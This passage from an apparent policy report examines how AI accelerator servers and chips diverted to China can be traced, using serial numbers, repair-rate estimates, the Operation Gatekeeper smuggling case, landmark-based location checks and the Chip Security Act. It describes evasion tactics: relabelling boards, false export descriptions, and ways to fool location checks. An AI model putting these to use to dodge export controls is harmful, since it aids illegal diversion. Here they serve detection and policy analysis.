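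If the maker had been given the serial number of one of those servers, it could have looked up when the server left the factory. A date after November 2023 would have ruled out old stock. An earlier date would have been less conclusive, because the server could have spent months in a third country before it reached the reseller. Gigabyte's answer about the Shanghai rack included the approximate date of the sale and the country of the first buyer, which is the kind of information that was missing in 2024.

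C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials. A purchase contract can show who received a chip, but an investigator also needs a serial number to find the original sale.

### Why it is easier to trace backwards

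To trace a server found in China back to its original sale, an investigator needs one intact serial number and one record holder who is willing to answer. The maker usually has a record of the first sale, and the investigator can skip everyone who held the server in between. Tracing forwards would mean following every server from the factory in case one goes missing.

Suppose a server changes hands five times, and an investigator has an 80% chance of obtaining an honest record of each sale. The chance of obtaining all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Now suppose a server found in China has a 90% chance of still having a readable number, and the maker has a 95% chance of matching that number to a sale. The investigator can then identify the first buyer about 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95). These percentages are invented, but a trace with two requirements will usually succeed more often than one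 with five.

Forward tracing also takes much more work than backward tracing. A seller that checked 10,000 servers every three months for three years would make 120,000 checks. If 50 of the servers later turned up in China, tracing them backwards would take 50 searches.

The backward trace identifies only the two ends of the route, which in the Shanghai case are a customer in Malaysia and a borrower in China. To find out who diverted the rack, an investigator would have to ask the Malaysian customer where it went, then ask the next holder the same question. The trace then depends on the same handover records as forward tracing, and those records may have to come from the person who diverted the rack, who has the most reason to hide them.

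Even counting one buyer's GPUs is difficult. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that customs data showed Megaspeed importing more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and late 2025, while Nvidia's records listed about 86,000. EconoTimes does not explain where it got these figures, so they are weak evidence. If they are roughly right, Megaspeed may have bought about 50,000 GPUs from sellers Nvidia did not know about. But the customs figure could also be wrong. Customs forms usually count servers, so someone may have had to estimate the number of GPUs, or may have counted machines twice when they moved between countries. Nvidia said its checks found no sign of diversion.

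Forward tracing can reveal that a machine is missing before anyone finds it in the wrong place. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would start requiring overseas buyers to use software that tracks the location of its products.

### Late discoveries and missing numbers

The Shanghai rack became known about a year after Gigabyte shipped it. Some of the leases in the Reuters story date from May 2024, two and a half years before the report. The owners could have used the machines throughout that time. A trace cannot undo that use, but it can still prevent further sales. Gigabyte believes it later sent the same Malaysian customer small quantities of additional equipment, and says it will stop shipments if the customer broke their agreement. If someone had found the rack in January, Gigabyte could have withheld some of those later shipments.

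Discovery also depends on luck. Journalists could find these machines because the owners had borrowed against them and the lenders had put serial numbers in a registry. A company that paid cash would have left no such filing. The nearly 400 servers came from the records of three companies that already interested reporters, so they are a poor guide to the number of diverted servers in China. Now that the method is public, borrowers may try to keep serial numbers out of the filings. Lenders have reason to resist, because without the numbers they could have trouble proving which machines they have a claim to.

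A trace cannot begin if nobody can read the server's serial number. Smugglers may have removed the label, as prosecutors allege smugglers did in the New York case. The number may still be stored in the server's electronics, but an investigator would need access to the machine to read it. A false number can be worse than a missing one, because it may lead investigators to an innocent customer.

The server's serial number also helps little once someone has taken the server apart. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers installed chips in data centres outside China, waited until the equipment had passed inspection, then dismantled it and shipped it to China. If the empty cases stay behind, investigators can use their serial numbers to identify the sale, but not to learn that the chips are in China.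 Tracing the chips would require the GPUs' own serial numbers and the as-built lists.

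## Replacing and moving boards and chips between servers

A server's as-built list gradually becomes wrong as technicians replace accelerators during repairs. Some accelerators also ship without a server from the start, so no integrator makes an as-built list for them.

### Which parts a technician can exchange

Lenovo lets customers replace the memory modules, power supplies, fans and most drives in its H100 and H200 server, but reserves replacement of the chassis, GPUs and baseboard for trained technicians. This instruction doesn't physically prevent others from replacing those parts. A large cloud company can train its own staff, and anyone with the right tools can undo the screws.

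The number of accelerators that move depends on what the technician exchanges.

| Part exchanged | Accelerators that move | Serial numbers that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card | Usually 1 | Server |
| Module | 1 | Server and baseboard |
| Loaded baseboard | Usually 8 | Server |
| Compute tray in a 72-GPU rack | 4 | Rack |
| Chassis | None | Baseboard and GPUs |

In the rack trays of Nvidia's GB200 generation, two GPUs share a board with a general-purpose processor, so a technician who replaces that board replaces both GPUs.

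When a technician replaces a server's chassis, all eight accelerators stay together, but the case they are in now has a different serial number unless the technician transfers the old one. An investigator who looks up the new number might find no record of a sale.

### What limits a move to another server

A module fits only the sockets of its own generation. The A100 uses Nvidia's SXM4 format and the H100 and H200 use SXM5, while Lenovo's part names for the B200 include SXM6. Lenovo's *Install the H100/H200 GPU baseboard* gives one procedure for both chips, with four screws per module and a shared service kit. The B200 needs its own kit and heat-conducting pads, and the technician has to tighten two diagonal screws at the same time. Neither the H100 nor the H200 would fit a B200 board, but an H200 could probably replace an H100 in the same socket. The board's firmware might not accept a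 mixture of the two.

Moving a GPU module between an air-cooled server and a liquid-cooled one also means changing its cooling parts, even if the chips are identical. The H100 and H200 server above cools its GPUs with liquid, through cold plates. Another Lenovo server has air ducts, and Lenovo lists its "GPU and heat sink module" as a single part.

A whole baseboard is easier to move between server brands than a single module, because Nvidia supplies HGX baseboards to many integrators and the GPUs stay connected to the switch chips that link them. The new server still needs a suitable mounting plate, cooling parts, cables and firmware. Lenovo warns that a technician may have to update firmware or drivers after replacing a part, but its instructions mention no electronic lock that ties a GPU or baseboard to one server.

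Plug-in cards have the fewest restrictions on moving between servers, because the expansion slot is an industry standard. The new server must still supply enough power and airflow, and many data-centre cards have no fan.

Some of Nvidia's competitors use a shared module format called OAM, the open accelerator module. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, sets the module's dimensions, connectors and power supply. AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 both use this format, and a companion standard describes a baseboard that holds eight modules. A server maker can therefore reuse much of one design for several brands of accelerator.

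OAM does not make accelerators interchangeable. An AMD module may fit a board built for Intel modules, but to work it also needs matching firmware, cooling and links to the neighbouring modules. For tracing, the main difference from SXM is that the format of an OAM baseboard does not show who made its chips, whereas an SXM board holds only Nvidia chips.

### How quickly repairs make an as-built list wrong

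Take the order of 100 servers with eight modules each. Suppose technicians replace a share r of the modules every year, and that each module is equally likely to fail. A server still matches its as-built list after t years only if nobody has replaced any of its eight modules. The share of servers that no longer match is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^(8t)

A value for r is hard to find because no operator of a large H100 or B200 cluster appears to have published how many modules it replaces each year.

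The closest published figure comes from much older chips. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) followed a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, through a year of continuous operation. Eight failures required a replacement device, equal to 6.25% of the number of GPUs. At that rate, 50 of the 800 accelerators in the 100 servers would be replaced in the first year. About 40% of the servers would no longer match their lists after one year, and 79% after three. But the eight failures include network cards and main processors, so the rate for GPUs alone may have been lower.

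Figures for newer chips mostly count interruptions to training rather than replacements. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Faults in the GPU's memory, computing circuits or temperature-related parts caused about 32% of them. If each server held eight GPUs, these faults caused about 3.3 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year.

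Meta's older Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. With eight GPUs per server, that is at least 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so the newer job appears to have run more smoothly.

Many of these faults leave the GPU usable. *Leto* (2026) gives the example of a memory error that stops one program but lets another start on the same GPU without a reset. It also cites two estimates of how often restarting on the same hardware is enough: 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. If the higher figure applied to the 32,000-GPU job, fewer than 1% of its GPUs would need a reset, repair or replacement each year.

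*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, covers 504 B200 GPUs over 55 days. The GPU driver recorded ten GPU failures, equivalent to about 13 per 100 GPUs per year. For every fault code involved, the report lists the remedy as a restart, a reset or a reboot rather than a new module.

At the other extreme, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% per month at IBM, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. If those are rates per server, between 22% and 46% of servers would have at least one failure in a year. However, the failures could be in any part.

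The table shows what different replacement rates would do to the 100-server order.

| Modules replaced per year | Basis | Chips changed in year 1 | Servers that no longer match after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32,000-GPU job, if restarts fix 73% of GPU faults | 8 | 8% | 21% |
| 3.3% | Same job, if every GPU fault led to a replacement | 26 | 24% | 55% |
| 5% | Round-number assumption | 40 | 34% | 71% |
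| 6.25% | *DumpsterCluster*, if all eight failures were GPUs | 50 | 40% | 79% |

The lower half of this range seems more likely for a well-run cluster of recent chips. A bad batch could fail far more often. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites an analysis of the 18,688 GPUs in the American supercomputer Titan, which ran from 2012 to 2019. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing.

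The formula probably overstates the number of servers affected, because failures are concentrated in certain servers. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Some of those exclusions were precautions, so they are only a rough guide to hardware faults. But the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs, also found that machines with earlier failures were more likely to fail again, even after repair. If the 50 replacements in the first year were spread two to a server, only 25 servers would stop matching, not 40.

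### Why a partial match is still useful

Most of the chip identifiers on an old as-built list are still correct. Even if 6.25% of modules left their original servers each year, about 82% would still be there after three years. An investigator who compared all eight identifiers in each server would find an average of between six and seven matches.

The number of mismatches also helps distinguish repairs from something more serious. Under the same assumptions, only about 4% of servers would have four or more replaced modules after three years, and the chance that separate repairs had replaced all eight is about one in a million. If none of the eight numbers match, someone has almost certainly exchanged the whole baseboard, and the baseboard's serial number should confirm it.

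That could still be a legitimate repair, since a technician may exchange everything at once when the board itself is faulty. If so, the maker's service records should show a replacement board. Ignoring mismatches would let an exchange of all eight GPUs go unnoticed, but treating every mismatch as evidence of diversion would mean accusing many honest owners.

### Repairs, transfers and removals

Owners also move working parts between their own servers. A technician who suspects a GPU is faulty may swap it with one from another server to see whether the fault moves with it. An owner can also take modules from a server with a broken motherboard to keep others running. If technicians made 20 swaps, each between a different pair of servers, 40 of the 100 servers would no longer match their lists, though all 800 accelerators would still be in the building.

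An inspector can allow for this by comparing the chips with the list for the whole order. If all 800 numbers are present, it matters much less which server each one is in. The inspector needs access to every server, because a chip missing from one may be in another.

Permanently removing the accelerators is different, but it can look the same in the records. The table shows which records would normally include each event.

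| Event | Server label and asset register | Maker's service records | GPU list from the running server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty replacement of one module | No change | Should show the repair | One new serial number |
| Warranty replacement of a loaded baseboard | No change | Should show the repair | Eight new serial numbers |
| Exchange between two servers with one owner | No change | No change | New serial numbers in both |
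| Removal of all accelerators | No change | No change | No GPUs |

The buyer's asset register usually lists only servers, so an accountant may keep recording a server at its full value after someone has removed its most expensive parts. Software that monitors the GPUs would detect the removal immediately, but the owner controls that software and can switch it off.

### Operation Gatekeeper

A smuggler who buys baseboards separately does not have to remove them from servers. Most of the hardware that U.S. authorities detained in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation they announced in December 2025, was not in servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a group exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025.

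Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The company had agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s, according to Click2Houston (2025), a local news site. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia. Both had pleaded not guilty when The Wire China, a news magazine, reported on the case in March 2026, so the accounts below of their conduct are allegations.

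The Wire China identified the seller of Hsu's GPUs as Lenovo. Hao Global first bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million, or $180,000 each. It then ordered 300 more, which carried eight GPUs each, for a total of 2,400. Court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling, and the company said Hsu had falsified his identity and paperwork.

A baseboard sold on its own has no server serial number, so an investigator would have to start from the serial numbers of the board or its GPUs.

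#### One pile of hardware, two inventories

In May 2025 BIS detained about $30 million worth of this kind of hardware from a warehouse in New Jersey. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's affidavit in the case against Yuan, includes the agency's inventory and one carried by people whom Yuan allegedly sent to inspect the goods. The totals suggest that the two lists correspond as follows.

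| The inspectors' list | BIS's list |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 43 A100 "modules" | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 baseboards of unknown model |
| 14 "cards" | 14 boxes of ten H200s |
| 2 whole servers and 29 "motherboards" | 31 servers |

If this pairing is right, each A100 "module" was a board that could hold eight accelerators. Someone who counted 43 modules as 43 chips could have missed about 300 chips. The number of loose H200s is also uncertain. Fourteen boxes of ten would make 140, but another document in the case refers to 100 H200 cards.

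At eight accelerators each, the 134 separate baseboards would hold 1,072 and the 31 servers would hold 248. Checking server serial numbers would therefore have covered less than a fifth of the accelerators in the warehouse, even if every server label had been genuine.

#### New labels on the boards and modules

The group allegedly also hid the labels on the baseboards and modules. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), the affidavit in the case against Gong, describes workers covering Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One member of the group chat asked for measurements so that the new labels would cover both. One photograph showed a baseboard with eight SANDKYAN labels, presumably one for each module. New labels on the boxes had their own serial numbers and listed the contents as an "Adapter Group".

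On 29 April 2025, Gong allegedly told the group to expect 60 units, which the agent took to mean baseboards. A member reported that evening that all 60 were done. At eight GPUs per baseboard, the group would have finished 480 GPUs in less than a day.

A New York shipping company then filed exports to Canada that described the goods as "adapters" and left the export classification blank. An official searching the export filings for AI hardware would have found neither a product name nor a ".z" mark.

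BIS agents had the boards but could not identify the model of 23 of them because the labels had been altered. The electronic serial numbers were probably intact, but a customs post is unlikely to have a suitable server for reading them.

#### 85 modules on one pallet

The smallest shipment in the affidavits contained 85 loose A100 modules, worth about $663,000. They had been in the offices of Yuan's company in Virginia, where an employee cooperating with investigators removed the Nvidia labels and gave the labels to agents. The export papers called the goods "PCIE Modules" and "Contactors Controller". BIS stopped the shipment before it left for Taiwan, and agents opened all 26 boxes to find out what was inside.

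Eighty-five modules fitted on one pallet, but they would fill more than ten eight-GPU servers. Ten such servers would weigh over a tonne and be much harder to pass off as small electrical parts. The buyer needs suitable baseboards and servers to use the modules, so this trade probably serves people who already have them, including owners who need spares.

Exporters can also falsely describe chips as spare parts. After BIS detained the New Jersey goods, a member of one of Yuan's group chats allegedly proposed paperwork describing the modules and H200 cards as American "stock for maintenance services". An official could test such a claim by comparing the shipment with the size of the buyer's fleet. At a replacement rate of 6.25% a year, the 728 GPUs on 91 baseboards would be a year's spares for more than 11,000 GPUs, and a buyer with that many should be able to show where they are.

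### Servers with their chips removed

There is little public evidence that anyone has removed the accelerators from genuine servers and kept the cases to deceive inspectors. In the New York case, Fortune (2026) described the machines in the warehouse as physical replicas, and an FBI official in the U.S. Department of Justice announcement called them "bogus equipment". Tom's Hardware called them "dummy (empty shell) servers", which could be misread as meaning real Supermicro cases without GPUs.

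The closest example is a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers supplying DeepSeek dismantled equipment after it had passed inspection. It is unclear from the report whether they kept the cases to show a later inspector.

Smugglers may have had little reason to remove boards or chips from servers. If replicas satisfy the inspectors, shipping the whole server is simpler, and the buyer can use it immediately. The lack of known cases may also be because inspectors missed them, since an inspector who reads only labels would never discover an emptied server.

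A server with its GPUs removed would pass some checks that a replica would fail. Its case and label are genuine, and its serial number matches the seller's records. It may also start normally, because it still has its main processors and memory. An inspector who switches it on therefore has to read the list of GPUs as well.

An empty server case does not prove that its GPUs were diverted. The owner may have moved them to another server or sent the baseboard away for repair, and factories also sell barebones servers without accelerators. If the server was sold with eight GPUs, the owner should be able to produce either the missing chips or a repair record. An inspector who has the original serial numbers can check that the owner isn't presenting different chips.

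## Controls on the chip itself and the server records they depend on

An accelerator's private key stays with the chip when someone relabels its board, moves it to another server or ships it without a server. Several American proposals would use that key to check where chips are by having each chip answer a timed challenge over the internet. A correct, prompt answer shows that a particular genuine chip is in roughly the expected part of the world, but not whose it is or whether it should be there.

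### How a timed location check works

The check needs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a design document that builds on a 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne, describes the exchange. A landmark sends a message to the server that holds the chip. Most GPUs cannot run the procedure themselves, so the server's main processor receives the message and passes it to the GPU. The GPU signs a reply with its private key, the main processor sends the reply back, and the landmark records the round-trip time. The landmark typically repeats the measurement 20 times and keeps the shortest time, which is the least affected by congestion.

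No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ c × RTT / 2

Here d is the distance from the landmark to the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300 kilometres per millisecond) and RTT is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 150 kilometres to the limit.

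Suppose a landmark in Singapore tests a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a straight cable would give a round trip of about 3 milliseconds. Real cables take detours and pass through equipment that adds delay, so 8 milliseconds is more realistic. Even at the full speed of light, a signal could travel at most 1,200 kilometres each way in that time, so the chip must be within that distance of Singapore. China's southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there or in mainland China.

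| Reply time at the Singapore landmark | Maximum distance | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | Everywhere except Singapore and its surroundings |
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | Hainan and mainland China |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | Shanghai, but only just |
| 60 ms | 9,000 km | Almost nowhere in Asia |

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server timing it, because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slow reply could come from Shanghai or from a badly connected building in Kuala Lumpur. The design document recommends flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of slow replies over hours or days.

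The limit would also grow by 1,500 kilometres if the GPU took 10 milliseconds to produce a signature and the landmark had no secure way to subtract that time. The landmark could tighten the limit by a third by assuming that signals travel only at fibre speed, but a smuggler might then cheat with a faster radio or satellite link.

### How accurate it is, and how it could fail

According to the design document, researchers have located ordinary computers this way to within about 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. Results for GPUs vary more. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of its declared site but an older V100 only within 270 kilometres, because the nearest reliable landmark to the V100 was farther away.

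That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not a data centre in Johor Bahru from one in Singapore, about 25 kilometres away in a different country. According to the design document, Taiwan, which is close to the Chinese coast, would need a particularly dense network of landmarks.

The timing shows only that something near the landmark answered, while the signature links the answer to a particular chip. If a computer in Singapore forwards the challenge to a GPU in Shanghai, the extra distance delays the reply. But if smugglers could copy the GPU's private key, the computer in Singapore could sign the reply itself while the GPU worked in Shanghai. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores recognising a GPU from physical differences in its hardware, so that a check would not depend on a stored key alone.

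Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say that engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. They list other attacks smugglers could try, such as taking control of a landmark or using fast private cables to make a chip seem closer.

### 800 chips and one licence

If BIS licensed the order of 100 servers with eight H200s each for one buyer in Malaysia, the licence would cover 100 servers, but 800 chips would respond to the landmarks once the buyer switched the servers on. Each response would contain the chip's identity, a time and a maximum distance, but not the buyer's name, the licence number or a server serial number.

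If the landmark network also receives responses from 50,000 other accelerators in the region, its operator cannot tell which 800 belong to this licence. Five missing servers would reduce the total from 50,800 to 50,760, and a delivery to a new customer could hide the drop.

Suppose eight of the chips respond from near Shanghai. This is much stronger evidence than a serial number in a loan document, because it shows that genuine H200s are running there. It still doesn't prove smuggling, since the United States has licensed small amounts of H200 products for specific customers in China. An official needs several records to find out where these eight came from.

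| Question | Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Which GPU and baseboard does this key belong to? | Production records | Nvidia |
| Which server contains that baseboard? | As-built list | Integrator |
| Who bought that server? | Shipment record | Integrator or distributor |
| Which licence covered the sale? | Licence file | Exporter and BIS |

A gap in any row stops the search unless another record fills it. Even without an as-built list, Nvidia's records may link the chip to the order, and so to the first buyer. If the exporter had given BIS a list of all 800 chip identifiers with the licence application, the official could skip the server.

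The link from chip to order matters more than the link from chip to server when checking whether a buyer's chip is in the wrong country. The server becomes important when an inspector has to find the chip in a data centre in person, or when chips stop responding.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without such a body, each seller might know only its own customer.

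### The Chip Security Act

The main legislative proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and its supporters in Congress have since rewritten several times. The original Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that products be "outfitted with" location verification. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In August 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives published an amendment that extended the deadline to a year and required notification from anyone with an export licence or other authorisation.

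The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill. The table compares the versions.

| Version | Deadline | What the product needs | Who has to report problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification | Exporters |
| August 2025 | 1 year | A mechanism that permits location verification | Licence holders |
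| June 2026 | 1 year | A mechanism that can verify whether someone has diverted it | Commerce decides |

The June text counts four kinds of measure as a "chip security mechanism": on-site audits or inventories, statements by a trusted company that it can account for all its products, timed checks with a landmark server, and anything else that Commerce finds convincing. Despite the name, an employee reading labels by hand can qualify. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author has no legal background, points out that the March version asks for "periodic" inspections but not random ones, which matters because an owner who knows the date in advance can prepare.

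#### Is a server a chip?

Under the June text, a "covered integrated circuit product" is a chip, computer or other product with one of the AI export classifications. These include 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. An HGX server is therefore a covered product, and so is each of its eight accelerators when sold separately.

The text allows Commerce to keep a record of covered products, with the location and current end user of each. For the example order, a record with either 100 entries, one per server, or 800, one per chip, would seem to satisfy that wording. If Commerce chose 100 entries and exporters chose timed checks, nobody could match the chips' responses to the record. The regulations could solve this by requiring chip identifiers, since the text lets Commerce demand information from companies at almost every stage, including manufacture, sale and export.

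Commerce must require that the product "be secured", without identifying who must secure it, and must ask for public comments on which categories of people must comply. Contract chip factories such as TSMC are exempt unless they also design the product. The remaining candidates are the designer, integrator, exporter and buyer. A designer could provide the firmware for a timed check, but only the buyer can open the firewall, and the integrator often has the list of parts.

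According to the text, a company that wants to vouch for its own products must keep secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. It would therefore need to know when a technician replaces a module and what happens to the old one.

#### Status in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not law in early December 2026. It was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including a group of bills on chip sales to China in the defence bill, but it does not name them. Even if Congress passed the June text of the Chip Security Act that month, the requirement might not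 take effect until December 2027.

Other proposals rely on BIS's existing powers. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, suggested combining location software with a duty to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. The notifications would name the buyer, which a timed check does not. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes easier export terms for chips with such safeguards. It cites an existing BIS authorisation for trusted data centres. Applicants must be able to verify that chips have stayed in the intended country, and timed checks are one permitted method.

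### How Nvidia's location software identifies machines

Nvidia already has software for part of this job, an optional tool called Fleet Intelligence that it announced in December 2025 for customers who want to monitor their GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and it sends information to an Nvidia website. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that the agent is open source and can only observe, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a smuggled chip.

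On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its location-tracking tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the tool infers location from server data and communication delays. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that BIS audits use its records. Megaspeed alone reportedly bought about 86,000 GPUs between 2023 and late 2025, so the tool covers a small part of the market.

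Fleet Intelligence lists hardware by machine. Nvidia's manual describes an inventory in which users click a machine's host name to see its details. The agent can also display two other machine identifiers and the GPU configuration, according to Nvidia's instructions for the program. The table shows where these identifiers normally come from.

| Identifier | Who normally sets it | What can change it |
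|---|---|---|
| Host name | The owner | Renaming the machine |
| Machine ID | The operating system | Reinstalling the system |
| System UUID | The server maker | Replacing the motherboard |
| Compute zone (a site or group of servers) | The owner, through the agent | Changing the agent's settings |

Nvidia's list of items for this command does not include the server serial number, which appears in shipment records. For the example order, the inventory might show 100 machines with names like "gpu-node-57", while the integrator's records would show 100 serial numbers, and somebody would have to match them. The agent runs on the same machine as nvidia-smi, so it could probably collect the chip identifiers and, on newer racks, the chassis serial number with little extra work.

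A more serious limit is that the agent supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, according to Nvidia's installation notes. It runs on the previous generation, Hopper, but without attestation. Hopper chips include the H100 and H200, which were in most of the nearly 400 servers that reporters identified in Chinese loan filings. For these chips, an auditor has to trust information from software on the owner's machine.

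Whether the requirement applies also depends on who the buyer is. A rule for neoclouds might not have covered the Taiwanese company that ordered 130 servers, which was a trader that claimed to be the end user. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customer sites after shipment. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling.

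### The case for checking chips

Supporters argue that a check on the chip itself works in cases where labels fail. A new sticker, like those in the Gatekeeper case, does not change a chip's key. A module keeps its key when a technician moves it to another server, so the check needs no correction for ordinary repairs as long as the record lists individual chips. The non-working replicas in the New York case would have failed the check because they could not have signed anything.

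It also seems cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that range is 0.5% of what one buyer allegedly spent on diverted servers in the New York case. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that his team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that in every one, timed checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

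Those costs do not appear to include keeping track of each chip's owner and intended location. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". It expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it, and recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

The industry seems more able to do it now than its public statements suggest. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's use of communication delays in Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account.

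### Security, cost and customer trust

Nvidia's public slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* explains that these chips also run in American government and military systems, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might use it to locate or disrupt them.

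The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that companies would prove their chips' locations themselves and could choose audits for sites without an internet connection. A second paper from the center, *The Chip Security Act*, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the June text, which says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch but does not forbid one. The text does tell Commerce to prioritize reducing security risks when it considers later improvements, and it exempts products inside the United States from the requirements.

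The risk depends on the design. A program that only signs random numbers gives an attacker little to exploit, while an agent that runs with high privileges on every server and sends data to a central website gives them more. Many of Nvidia's customers already accept such an agent because it helps them find faults. The stronger objection is that anyone who stole the central list would learn where a country's accelerators are and who owns them.

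CSIS asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. A foreign government that buys accelerators for its own use may dislike a product that has to communicate with servers approved by the US government. It is unknown how many customers would switch suppliers for that reason, and Nvidia has an interest in making the number sound large. Nvidia's decision to require foreign cloud companies to use location software suggests that it now considers the commercial damage bearable, at least among those customers.

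Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A GPU in a Singapore server might run ordinary cloud services for an American company, or belong to a cluster that an intermediary controls for a Chinese customer. Both would return the same location, however accurate the timing. An official can tell them apart only with records of who has the server and who rents it.

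### When a chip does not answer

Chips in a box or on a warehouse shelf cannot respond to a landmark. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, a timed check therefore provides little information between export and installation, when much of the alleged diversion in the New York case took place. After installation, a chip can also stop responding because of a fault, a firewall, a power cut or a sale to someone who keeps it offline.

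Knowing which chips fail to answer can help explain why, but only if someone knows which chips share a server. Suppose 24 of the 800 chips in the example do not answer. If they are spread across 24 servers, the likely causes are faults or network settings. If they are all the chips from three servers, those servers are switched off or gone. Both cases are a 3% shortfall, and the official needs the as-built lists to tell them apart. In the second case, the official can then give an inspector the three servers' serial numbers and ask to see the machines.

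Repairs make the shortfall harder to interpret. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, well below the estimates in the previous section. At that rate, about four of the 800 chips would permanently stop responding in the first year. At 6.25%, the highest estimate in that section, 50 would. The same number of unfamiliar chips would start responding in their place. Unless the owner reports repairs, the eight chips of one diverted server could easily be mistaken for replaced parts.

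A deadline for the first response would limit how long a buyer could claim that servers were in storage. If Company-1 in the New York case had been given 90 days to connect the servers it received in the spring of 2025, the deadline would have passed in August, four months before the Commerce Department's visit. A missed deadline would not have kept the servers out of China, but it would have given the seller a clear reason to refuse further orders. A smuggler could still connect the chips abroad, wait until they had responded a few times, and then move them, much as DeepSeek's suppliers reportedly waited for an inspection. The June text would let Commerce require a report when a check fails, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs.

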